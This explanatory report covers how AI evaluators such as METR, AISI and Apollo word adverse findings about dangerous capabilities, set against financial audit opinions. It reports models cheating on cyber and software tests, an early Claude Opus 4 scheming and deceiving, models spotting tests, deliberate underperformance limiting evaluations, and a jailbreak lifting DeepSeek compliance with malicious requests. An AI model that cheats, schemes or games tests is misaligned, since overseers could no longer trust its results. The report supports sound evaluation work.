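# How evaluators should report adverse findings about dangerous AI capabilities

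## Dangerous-capability findings and the people who use them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. It measures what the model can do when given such a task, even if no user has ever given it one. Developers, the companies that build the models, run these tests, and many also let outsiders run them before a model goes on sale. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release the model.

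The field has not yet settled on its terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. It defines an "audit" as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for the most capable AI at the end of 2025. There was, however, a growing number of evaluators, meaning people or bodies outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims.

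METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free model access. Apollo Research, another independent group, mainly studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. There are also specialist firms such as Irregular, which, like AISI, has measured how much better models get at hacking when they have a larger budget.

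### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer called Calder is about to release a model. Calder has published a safety policy with a capability threshold in it, meaning the level of a dangerous capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. For hacking, the threshold is that the model can take over a small, weakly defended company network without human help. Calder asks an outside evaluator to check, and hands over a version of the model that does not refuse requests, for ten working days. (Calder and its numbers are invented, but the shape of the test follows AISI's real ones.)

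The evaluator has sixty short capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intrusion combines dozens of steps, so the evaluator also has a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model starts with access to one machine and must take control of the whole network. This range has 25 steps and would take a human expert about fifteen hours. For comparison, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on a 32-step range, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

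The evaluator next tries to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. On the first day it gives the model a command line and a budget of two million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text, on average a bit shorter than a word). The model solves a third of the hardest puzzles and never gets past step 9 on the range. A report based on these results alone would be reassuring, but the evaluator's staff spend a week improving the setup. They give the model proper hacking tools and somewhere to keep notes, fix a bug that was cutting off its longer commands, and raise the budget to 50 million tokens. The model now solves two thirds of the hardest puzzles and takes over the network in three of ten attempts at the range.

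Those successes still need checking. The staff read the logs and find that in one run the model used a password that the range's builders had left in a file by mistake, so they discard that run. In practice, when AISI looked systematically for cheating in its cyber tests, all five models it examined had tried shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

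That leaves two clean takeovers in ten tries. Calder's policy does not specify a success rate for the threshold. The evaluator reasons that two in ten is enough, because an attacker can try again for about a hundred dollars, and concludes that the model has reached the threshold.

The written report gives the model version, the dates, the access Calder allowed, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and how many of them counted. It also says that the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model would do as well against a well-defended company. Without these details, the conclusion loses most of its meaning. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim with no account of how the capability was elicited describes little more than a test setup.

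### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Calder's model stayed the same from the first day to the last, and only the setup changed. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks it or that the evaluator hasn't yet found how to elicit it.

AISI's published numbers show the same pattern. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, which it concedes "understates what frontier models can do". Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt; without it, the model solved all six every time. Around 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with high computing budgets. For multi-step attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that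 performance keeps rising with the budget, with no sign of a plateau. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found that elicitation made much more difference on agent tasks than moving to a newer version of the model.

A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's cyber range for industrial control systems. It had stalled on the ordinary IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI later received a newer snapshot of the model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This suggests that a low score can go out of date quickly, but it doesn't prove that the earlier snapshot had a hidden capability, because the newer one may have been more capable.

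A model may also underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that behavioural tests can establish a lower bound on a capability, but not an upper bound unless the model being tested cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

How much weaker is the low score, then? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked it out for a simple case, and the answer has an exception in it. Take a test of 520 prompts and two hypotheses: the model produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts, which is too risky, or once in 2,000, which is acceptable. A clean sheet, with no harmful output at all, multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by

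(1 − 0.001)^520 / (1 − 0.0005)^520 ≈ 0.77.

After a clean result, someone who started at even odds would end up at about 44%, barely a change. A single harmful output multiplies the odds by 1.54 and takes the same person to about 61%. If the harm is ten times as common, so that the rates being compared are one in 100 prompts and one in 200, a clean result brings even odds down to about 7%. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence about common harms, but it is close to worthless for rare ones at any affordable test size.

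The calculations above concern how often a model does harm. When the question is whether it can do something at all, a success is again much stronger evidence than a failure. A reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by one over the chance of a false positive, so by 20 if that chance is 5%. A run of failures barely changes those odds, at least when even a capable model would seldom succeed.

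Evaluators read the logs because some positive results are false. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, had a misconfigured router that let models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models did take over the network, but they started from a better position than the designers had intended. High scores can also mislead about real-world harm, since test networks are usually simpler and quieter than real ones. For chemical and biological tests, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

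### Four kinds of bad news

People tend to lump adverse findings together, but an evaluator can deliver at least four different ones.

The plainest adverse finding is that a model has a dangerous capability. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did it in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI was not accusing OpenAI of anything. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the company had itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at its launch two weeks earlier, and AISI said its results supported that rating.

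A capability finding describes a model, so a charge of misconduct also requires facts about what people did. For example, the developer may have known of the capability and denied it, or promised safeguards at this capability level and released the model without them. The capability can also be useful, since defenders want a model that finds security holes as much as attackers do.

An evaluator may instead conclude that the evidence does not support the developer's claim that its model lacks a capability. If Calder had shared only its own test results, all from runs with a two-million-token budget, the evaluator might have written that these did not rule out a network takeover, without taking a view on whether the model could manage one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a real and fairly mild case. Outside reviewers examined Google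 DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme (roughly, to pursue hidden aims while evading oversight). For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the evidence on situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) moderately confirms that current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours the test suite measured, which is a much narrower claim than that they are unable to scheme.

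Sometimes an evaluator can't get the evidence it needs because its access or time was restricted, which financial auditors call a scope limitation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its responses. Those who get no access before release have to test the commercial version, where safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits may allow too few runs to support a conclusion. If Calder had allowed three days instead of ten, the evaluator would have had its first-day score but no time to discover how misleading it was. An evaluator in that situation can honestly report only that it doesn't know, and a hurried reader will probably take that for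 a pass.

Finally, the safeguards may be too weak for the model's capability. Testing this takes a different experiment, in which the refusals and filters are on and the evaluator tries to get around them. AISI ran Zero Energy with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show how well those safeguards work. *FUSE* (2026) explains why one number cannot measure both capability and safeguards. One model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, while another may refuse most requests but give usable help on the few it answers. Weak safeguards hardly matter on a model that can't hack anything. When the model can, a finding that its safeguards are weak is closer to a criticism of the developer than a finding about capability alone, because the developer chose the safeguards.

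### Who reads a finding, and what they decide

| Reader | Decision |
|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release the model, delay it, or add safeguards first |
| Regulator | Whether to step in, and with what demands |
| Customers | Whether to buy the model, and which of their systems to let it touch |
| Investors | Whether to put money into the developer, and at what price |
| Defenders | What to fix in their own networks, and how soon |
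| Attackers | Whether the model is worth getting hold of |
| Rival developers | Whether to match the capability, and whether their own models already have it |
| The public | How much risk to put up with, and what to ask of governments |

Developers act on evaluators' findings. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. They also argue that companies and government agencies could rely on a shared outside assessment instead of attempting their own, and that insurers, some of whom now exclude AI harms entirely, need a basis for pricing the risk. Most of these readers would be satisfied with a clear verdict.

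Defenders mainly need time. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin reported. How long they have depends partly on how soon cheaper models catch up. In 2025, AISI's internal evaluations put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, though it cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps. A finding about one company's closed model is therefore also a rough early warning that open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, may later gain the same capability.

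Attackers can read the same report. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, with attackers running automated hacking frameworks on cheap open models. Knowing that a model can take over a hardened network for $168 is useful to these attackers, and a full account of the tools and prompts used would be more useful. But a careful reader needs much of that account to judge whether the score is meaningful.

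An evaluator with an adverse finding therefore has three questions to settle. The first is whether to report the finding in free prose or in one of a few fixed categories, like those financial auditors use for their opinions. The second is how customers, markets, rivals and attackers will react to its release. The third is how to protect the finding from pressure by a developer that controls access and would have preferred a better result.

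## How AI evaluators word adverse findings now

Most evaluators report adverse findings in ordinary prose. METR comes closest to using a fixed scale, in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, where the company argues that the danger from its models is low. METR draws on its own tests in these reviews, but it mainly checks Anthropic's argument, so its adverse findings are usually that the argument is weak, and much less often that a model is dangerous.

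### METR's grades

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a draft report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding back doors in code or poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the overall risk was very low. It also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

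METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two grades for each of Anthropic's main claims. "Analytical rigor" is about whether the reasoning supports the claim, and "adequacy of information" is about whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. METR chose from three grades:

- "Sufficient": METR found no problems, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion.
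- "Significant issue(s)": at least one problem creates real uncertainty about the claim, but the key conclusion still stands.
- "Critical issue(s)": at least one problem is so severe that METR significantly disagrees with the key conclusion. METR gave no claim this grade.

A separate column records whether METR agrees with the claim, whatever it thinks of the argument. These are four of the more important rows, with the claims shortened:

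| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a "very low but not negligible" risk that misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6 leads to a catastrophe | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Uncertain |
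| Limits on the model's abilities, together with monitoring and security, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |

METR agreed with the headline claim, in the top row, despite finding significant issues in the reasoning for it. It based its agreement partly on the fact that by March the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. So a reader can infer that METR thought the risk was very low, but not that Anthropic's argument was enough to show it.

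METR marked the claim about hidden goals "uncertain" because the evidence didn't settle the question, though METR had not caught Opus 4.6 hiding anything. Anthropic had tested the model in artificial scenarios where a model with bad intentions might give itself away. METR expected that the model could often recognise these scenarios as tests, and thought they revealed little unless Anthropic also studied how that recognition changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR's own list of bad behaviour includes cheating on its software tasks, which it counted in 19 runs of Opus 4.6 and five of Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in quite the same way.

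The table is easy to misread because Anthropic wrote the claims and METR graded them as written. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, yet the row about what that assessment found has two grades of "sufficient" and an "agree", because the claim there is only that the assessment found nothing, which is true. METR's doubt about whether the assessment could have found anything is in the next row. A developer that words its claims narrowly can therefore expect better grades.

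The phrase "very low but not negligible" is also Anthropic's. The company had used it about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in an earlier report, the subject of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Opus 4.6 is more capable, and its risk could be several times higher and still fit the description. Since METR gave no number, a reader comparing the two headline conclusions can't tell whether the risk went up.

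### Objections that Anthropic answered in private

Below the table, METR lists its individual disagreements and marks how serious each one is. It labels a few "Issue resolved by private correspondence" instead, which means METR dropped the objection because Anthropic replied with information that isn't in the risk report.

How much this tells the public varies. In one case, METR had said that Anthropic could check whether the model reasons openly about its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally does on that test, and METR published the answer. In another, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR asked why. Anthropic gave METR some information about the cause, which METR found satisfactory but did not publish. An outsider learns only that an explanation exists and that METR accepted it, and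 has to trust METR about the rest, though this is still better than METR silently deleting the objection.

Private answers sometimes only softened an objection. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR at first had a significant issue with how little it had disclosed about the scan. It downgraded this to a minor issue after Anthropic shared more results, even though it also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. (Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand.)

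Anthropic also told METR in the correspondence that its own test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a secret side task had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, so METR wrote a second one. The grades in the table come from the second review, which covers the 3 March draft of the report. The second review leaves out two significant issues, six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence, all of which METR lists in an appendix. METR (2026) recommends reading the earlier review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

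### Inadequate evidence for a conclusion METR accepted

METR's May 2026 review is harsher, although its grades hardly reflect this. It covers part of another Anthropic report, from February, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

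The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met this threshold. METR asked for more information, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's flaws.

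The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen it, so even if everyone had chosen it, the risk could still have been substantial. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have nudged people. The survey's title included the safety level that Anthropic was hoping to rule out, and staff read in its opening line that their answers would be a main input into that decision. The key question was in a table with a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how much AI changes their own work, as it had found in its randomised trials with software developers.

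Five of the 16 at first gave more worrying answers. Three said the model was likely to reach the threshold within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant, and afterwards reported that nobody thought the threshold had been met. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey.

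One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and in effect counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress enormously without doing so. For example, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction.

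METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

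This is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but reflects poorly on how Anthropic had assessed it, and the problem with the assessment matters more for the next model. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have months of public use as evidence, so it needs an argument that works without that evidence.

The grades don't convey any of this. As in March, the headline claim got "significant issue(s)" for rigor and an "agree". METR came close to using its worst grade. Without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and marked some issues as critical if the answers weren't good enough. But METR defines an issue as critical only if it makes METR disagree with the conclusion. A developer's argument that fails can therefore still get the middle grade if its conclusion is right for other reasons, and METR would give the same grade to a decent argument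 with one significant flaw. That makes some sense for readers who mainly want to know whether the model is dangerous, but those who want to know how far to trust the developer's next report have to read the prose.

METR again wrote two reviews. In the original, it had a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because of the miscounted response. In the updated review, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct this, so it grades the information "sufficient" and mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. METR (2026) published both and advised people to read the original. People reading Anthropic's corrected report need the updated review to see which objections still apply, while people judging Anthropic's reliability need the original to see what Anthropic wrote before METR checked it.

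### "Less than two" or "roughly two"

METR's next review of this kind, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), contains something closer to a capability finding. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two statements are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. But someone who reads only "risk was low" will miss that a warning may have been due, and someone who reads only "crossed the threshold" may think METR considered the models dangerous.

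Much of the disagreement was about a factor of two. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation.)

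In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

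Anthropic's statement was defensible as a best guess, because 1.97 is less than two and the company believed its estimate was probably too high. But the statement implies too much precision, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below two and nobody can measure the pace of AI research nearly that accurately. METR later estimated 1.9 from benchmark scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was similar, the chance that the true figure was above two was close to 50%.

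Public readers could not have guessed this, because "not yet by a factor of 2" would be just as true of a speed-up of 1.2, which is nowhere near the threshold. In August, the news service Benzinga repeated the message in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), reporting that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. If Anthropic had published the estimate, the range and its reasons for thinking the estimate too high, readers could have judged how close the speed-up was to the threshold.

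METR's word "plausible" is not very precise either, since it could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance. METR had criticised Anthropic's survey for a similar problem, lumping together everything below 50%. METR gave more numbers in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

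In the week METR published, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported. On 10 November it amended the filing, stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Reports without grades

Britain's AISI uses no grades. When the British government set the institute up in 2023, it said the goal was not to designate any AI system as "safe", and AISI mostly reports what a model did and under what conditions. Its report on the Zero Energy range is typical: it gives a success rate, a cost and a note that OpenAI's safeguards were off. A reader can infer a minimum level of capability from this, but must work out how much danger that means for a real company.

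Prose lets AISI attach a caveat to the exact result that needs it. For example, AISI explained why Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, and a single grade for industrial hacking would have left out that explanation.

Apollo Research has gone further and advised a developer against deploying a model. Its findings often appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe their tests. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo reported that an early version of the model schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying that version, either inside Anthropic or outside. The wording is plain, but the advice applied to the early version. Anthropic wrote that it had since fixed the underlying problem, and it released a later version. It would therefore be wrong to say that Apollo either opposed or cleared the release of the final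 model.

According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It found nothing egregious in preliminary testing, but the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. METR had the same worry about the model and still agreed that the risk was very low. The two groups were answering different questions, though someone who saw only the outcomes could easily think they disagreed. Apollo was trying to learn about the model's alignment from its behaviour in tests, while METR was judging overall risk and could also consider the model's limited abilities, Anthropic's monitoring and weeks of public use.

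The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission because it can download them. No developer can limit its time with the model or ask to see a draft. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with "shortcomings and risks" in the headline, which is blunter than anything in METR's reviews. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

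This kind of comparison shows which model is easier to misuse, but not whether the DeepSeek model is capable enough for the misuse to be catastrophic. CAISI may also be biased, because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and the Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The results may well be right, but a reader should ask whether an evaluator is independent of other interests as well as of the developer.

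### Audit cards and the missing context

With or without grades, a finding is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know who did the test, with what access and on what terms. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard checklist for this information, which evaluators could publish separately or include in an existing report. It has six features:

| Feature | What the evaluator should report |
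|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise, background and track record |
| What | The system and the type of property tested, the purpose, and what would make the result out of date |
| How | The procedure, why it measures the right thing, and how to interpret the scores |
| Access and resources | The level of access to the model, whether safeguards were on, and the time, computing power and money available |
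| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can send corrections |

Evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of the work.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. They scored how fully a report described the work, not how good the work was. An evaluator that explained why nobody had reviewed its methods could get full marks for review.

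Reports did reasonably well on what the evaluators tested (an average score of 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15), but scored much lower on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only seven of the 20 specified the evaluators' resources. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. No report explicitly stated what would make its results obsolete. This is a serious omission because a newer snapshot of the same model can pass a test that an earlier one failed.

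Outside evaluators did worse on integrity than developers. Of the 20 reports, the seven from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo and the British and American institutes) all scored zero. Three of the 13 developers' reports got one point each, mostly for describing contracts with the people who provided human baselines, not with the evaluators. Readers of the seven outside reports had no way to check whether anyone behaved improperly, but a zero doesn't mean that anyone did. The sample is also small and the scale coarse.

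METR has since become much more open about this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by stating that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". For its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it worked without pay, relied primarily on information from Anthropic, and gave the company a chance to edit the text before METR signed off on it. Readers now know to give a favourable sentence in that summary less weight than the same sentence in a review that the developer couldn't edit.

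There has also been some progress on the problem of findings going out of date. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusion would also apply to later models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards and so give the model more chances for sabotage.

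Laws and company policies had done little to require this kind of disclosure. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, and two on the evaluators' access and resources.

Filling in the checklist takes time, which is scarce for evaluators with only a few days of access, and some of the answers may be confidential. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought that other evaluators currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, partly because policymakers have little time or technical background and often read the reports only at a high level. An audit card would give a busy official more context for a finding, but the official would still have to decide how bad the finding was.

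## How financial auditors' fixed opinions work

A financial auditor usually states the main conclusion about a company's accounts in one sentence, most of which standard-setters have already written. The auditor chooses between an unmodified (or "clean") opinion and three modified ones: a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion. By contrast, METR writes its reviews of Anthropic in its own words, and they run to many pages.

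### What a clean opinion covers

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether those accounts follow published accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, prescribes the contents of the auditor's report in *AS 3101*. The auditor states that the accounts are management's responsibility, names the accounting rules that apply, and gives the opinion that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows.

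A clean opinion means that the auditor believes a company's accounts contain no serious errors, not that the company is healthy. A company that lost $50 million last year can get one by reporting the loss correctly.

An error is material if its size or kind could change a reader's decision. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, but a smaller error can be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit.

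An audit gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material errors, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. Auditors can't be certain because they check only samples of transactions and many of the figures in the accounts are estimates.

Auditors also offer a cheaper service, called a review, which gives only "limited assurance". Companies often buy one for their half-year accounts. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line, and doesn't normally count stock or ask customers to confirm what they owe. The reviewer then concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. This is much weaker than a clean audit opinion, even if the accounts are equally good, because the reviewer has checked much less.

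### The decision rule

Outside the United States, most auditors follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* has a rule for choosing between the modified opinions, based on what is wrong and how far the effects spread:

| What is wrong | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
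|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If neither problem is material, the opinion is unmodified.

A problem is pervasive if its effects aren't confined to particular items in the accounts, if it affects only one item but that item makes up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts at all. The standard sets no percentage threshold, so auditors use their judgment to decide between a qualified and an adverse opinion.

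### One company, several audits

Pellam, an invented bicycle maker, reports a pre-tax profit of $20 million. Its auditor sets materiality at $1 million.

Suppose the auditor finds that Pellam left out a $300,000 repair bill, and managers don't want to reopen the accounts for it. The error is below $1 million and nothing else about it is troubling, so the auditor can give an **unmodified opinion**. But the auditor has to consider errors together, and four like this in the same direction would add up to $1.2 million.

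Now suppose Pellam values its unsold older models at the $8 million they cost to make, when they would sell for only $5 million. The accounting rules require the lower figure, so profit should be $17 million. The error is three times materiality but affects mainly one item, so the auditor gives a **qualified opinion**: the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" this error. The auditor must also describe the error and, if practicable, quantify it. A reader can then subtract the $3 million and use the rest of the accounts.

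The auditor would give an **adverse opinion** if Pellam had left out a subsidiary that lost $25 million and owed $90 million. The group's reported $20 million profit would really be a $5 million loss, and its sales, debts and cash flows would also be wrong. No simple correction would make these accounts usable, so the auditor would state that they do not present the group's position fairly.

Missing evidence is a different problem, because the accounts may still be correct. Suppose floods stopped the auditor from visiting a warehouse said to hold $4 million of stock, and no other records confirm what was there. The auditor gives a qualified opinion, this time "except for the possible effects of" the problem. If a fire had destroyed most of Pellam's sales and purchase records, the auditor would give a **disclaimer of opinion**, which means declining to give any opinion on the accounts.

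An auditor who can't carry out a planned check can still give a clean opinion if other evidence is sufficient. The auditor could have done so for the flooded warehouse if shipping records and later sales had established what was in it. Similarly, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research based on other evidence, although it thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate.

The IAASB's rules are stricter when managers impose the restriction. If Pellam's managers had kept the auditor out of the warehouse, the auditor would first have to ask them to reconsider, then tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If the auditor still couldn't get it and the possible error was material but contained, the auditor would qualify the opinion. If the error could be pervasive, the auditor would have to resign if the law and the stage of the audit allowed it, and otherwise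 disclaim an opinion.

### Warnings that leave the opinion unchanged

An auditor can draw attention to a problem without modifying the opinion. The mildest way is to add an emphasis paragraph, which points readers to something in the accounts, such as a big lawsuit whose outcome is uncertain.

Many reports also have a section on critical audit matters, which the international standards call key audit matters. The PCAOB defines these as matters that relate to material items, that the auditor raised or should have raised with the company's audit committee, and that "involved especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". The value of Pellam's old bicycles could well be one. The auditor would explain why the valuation was hard to check and how the audit dealt with it, but couldn't use this section in place of a qualified opinion. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least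 one critical audit matter, so having one isn't a sign of trouble.

A going-concern warning is more serious. Accounts normally assume that a company will stay in business, which affects how the company values its assets. If the auditor seriously doubts that it will, the report must contain a warning, but the opinion can still be clean because the accounts of a nearly bankrupt company may describe its position accurately.

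### The going-concern tests

In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to decide whether there is "substantial doubt" that the company can continue for a reasonable period of up to a year after the date of the accounts. The auditor looks for signs such as repeated losses, missed loan payments or the loss of a main customer, and considers whether management's plans are likely to fix the problem. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph that uses those words.

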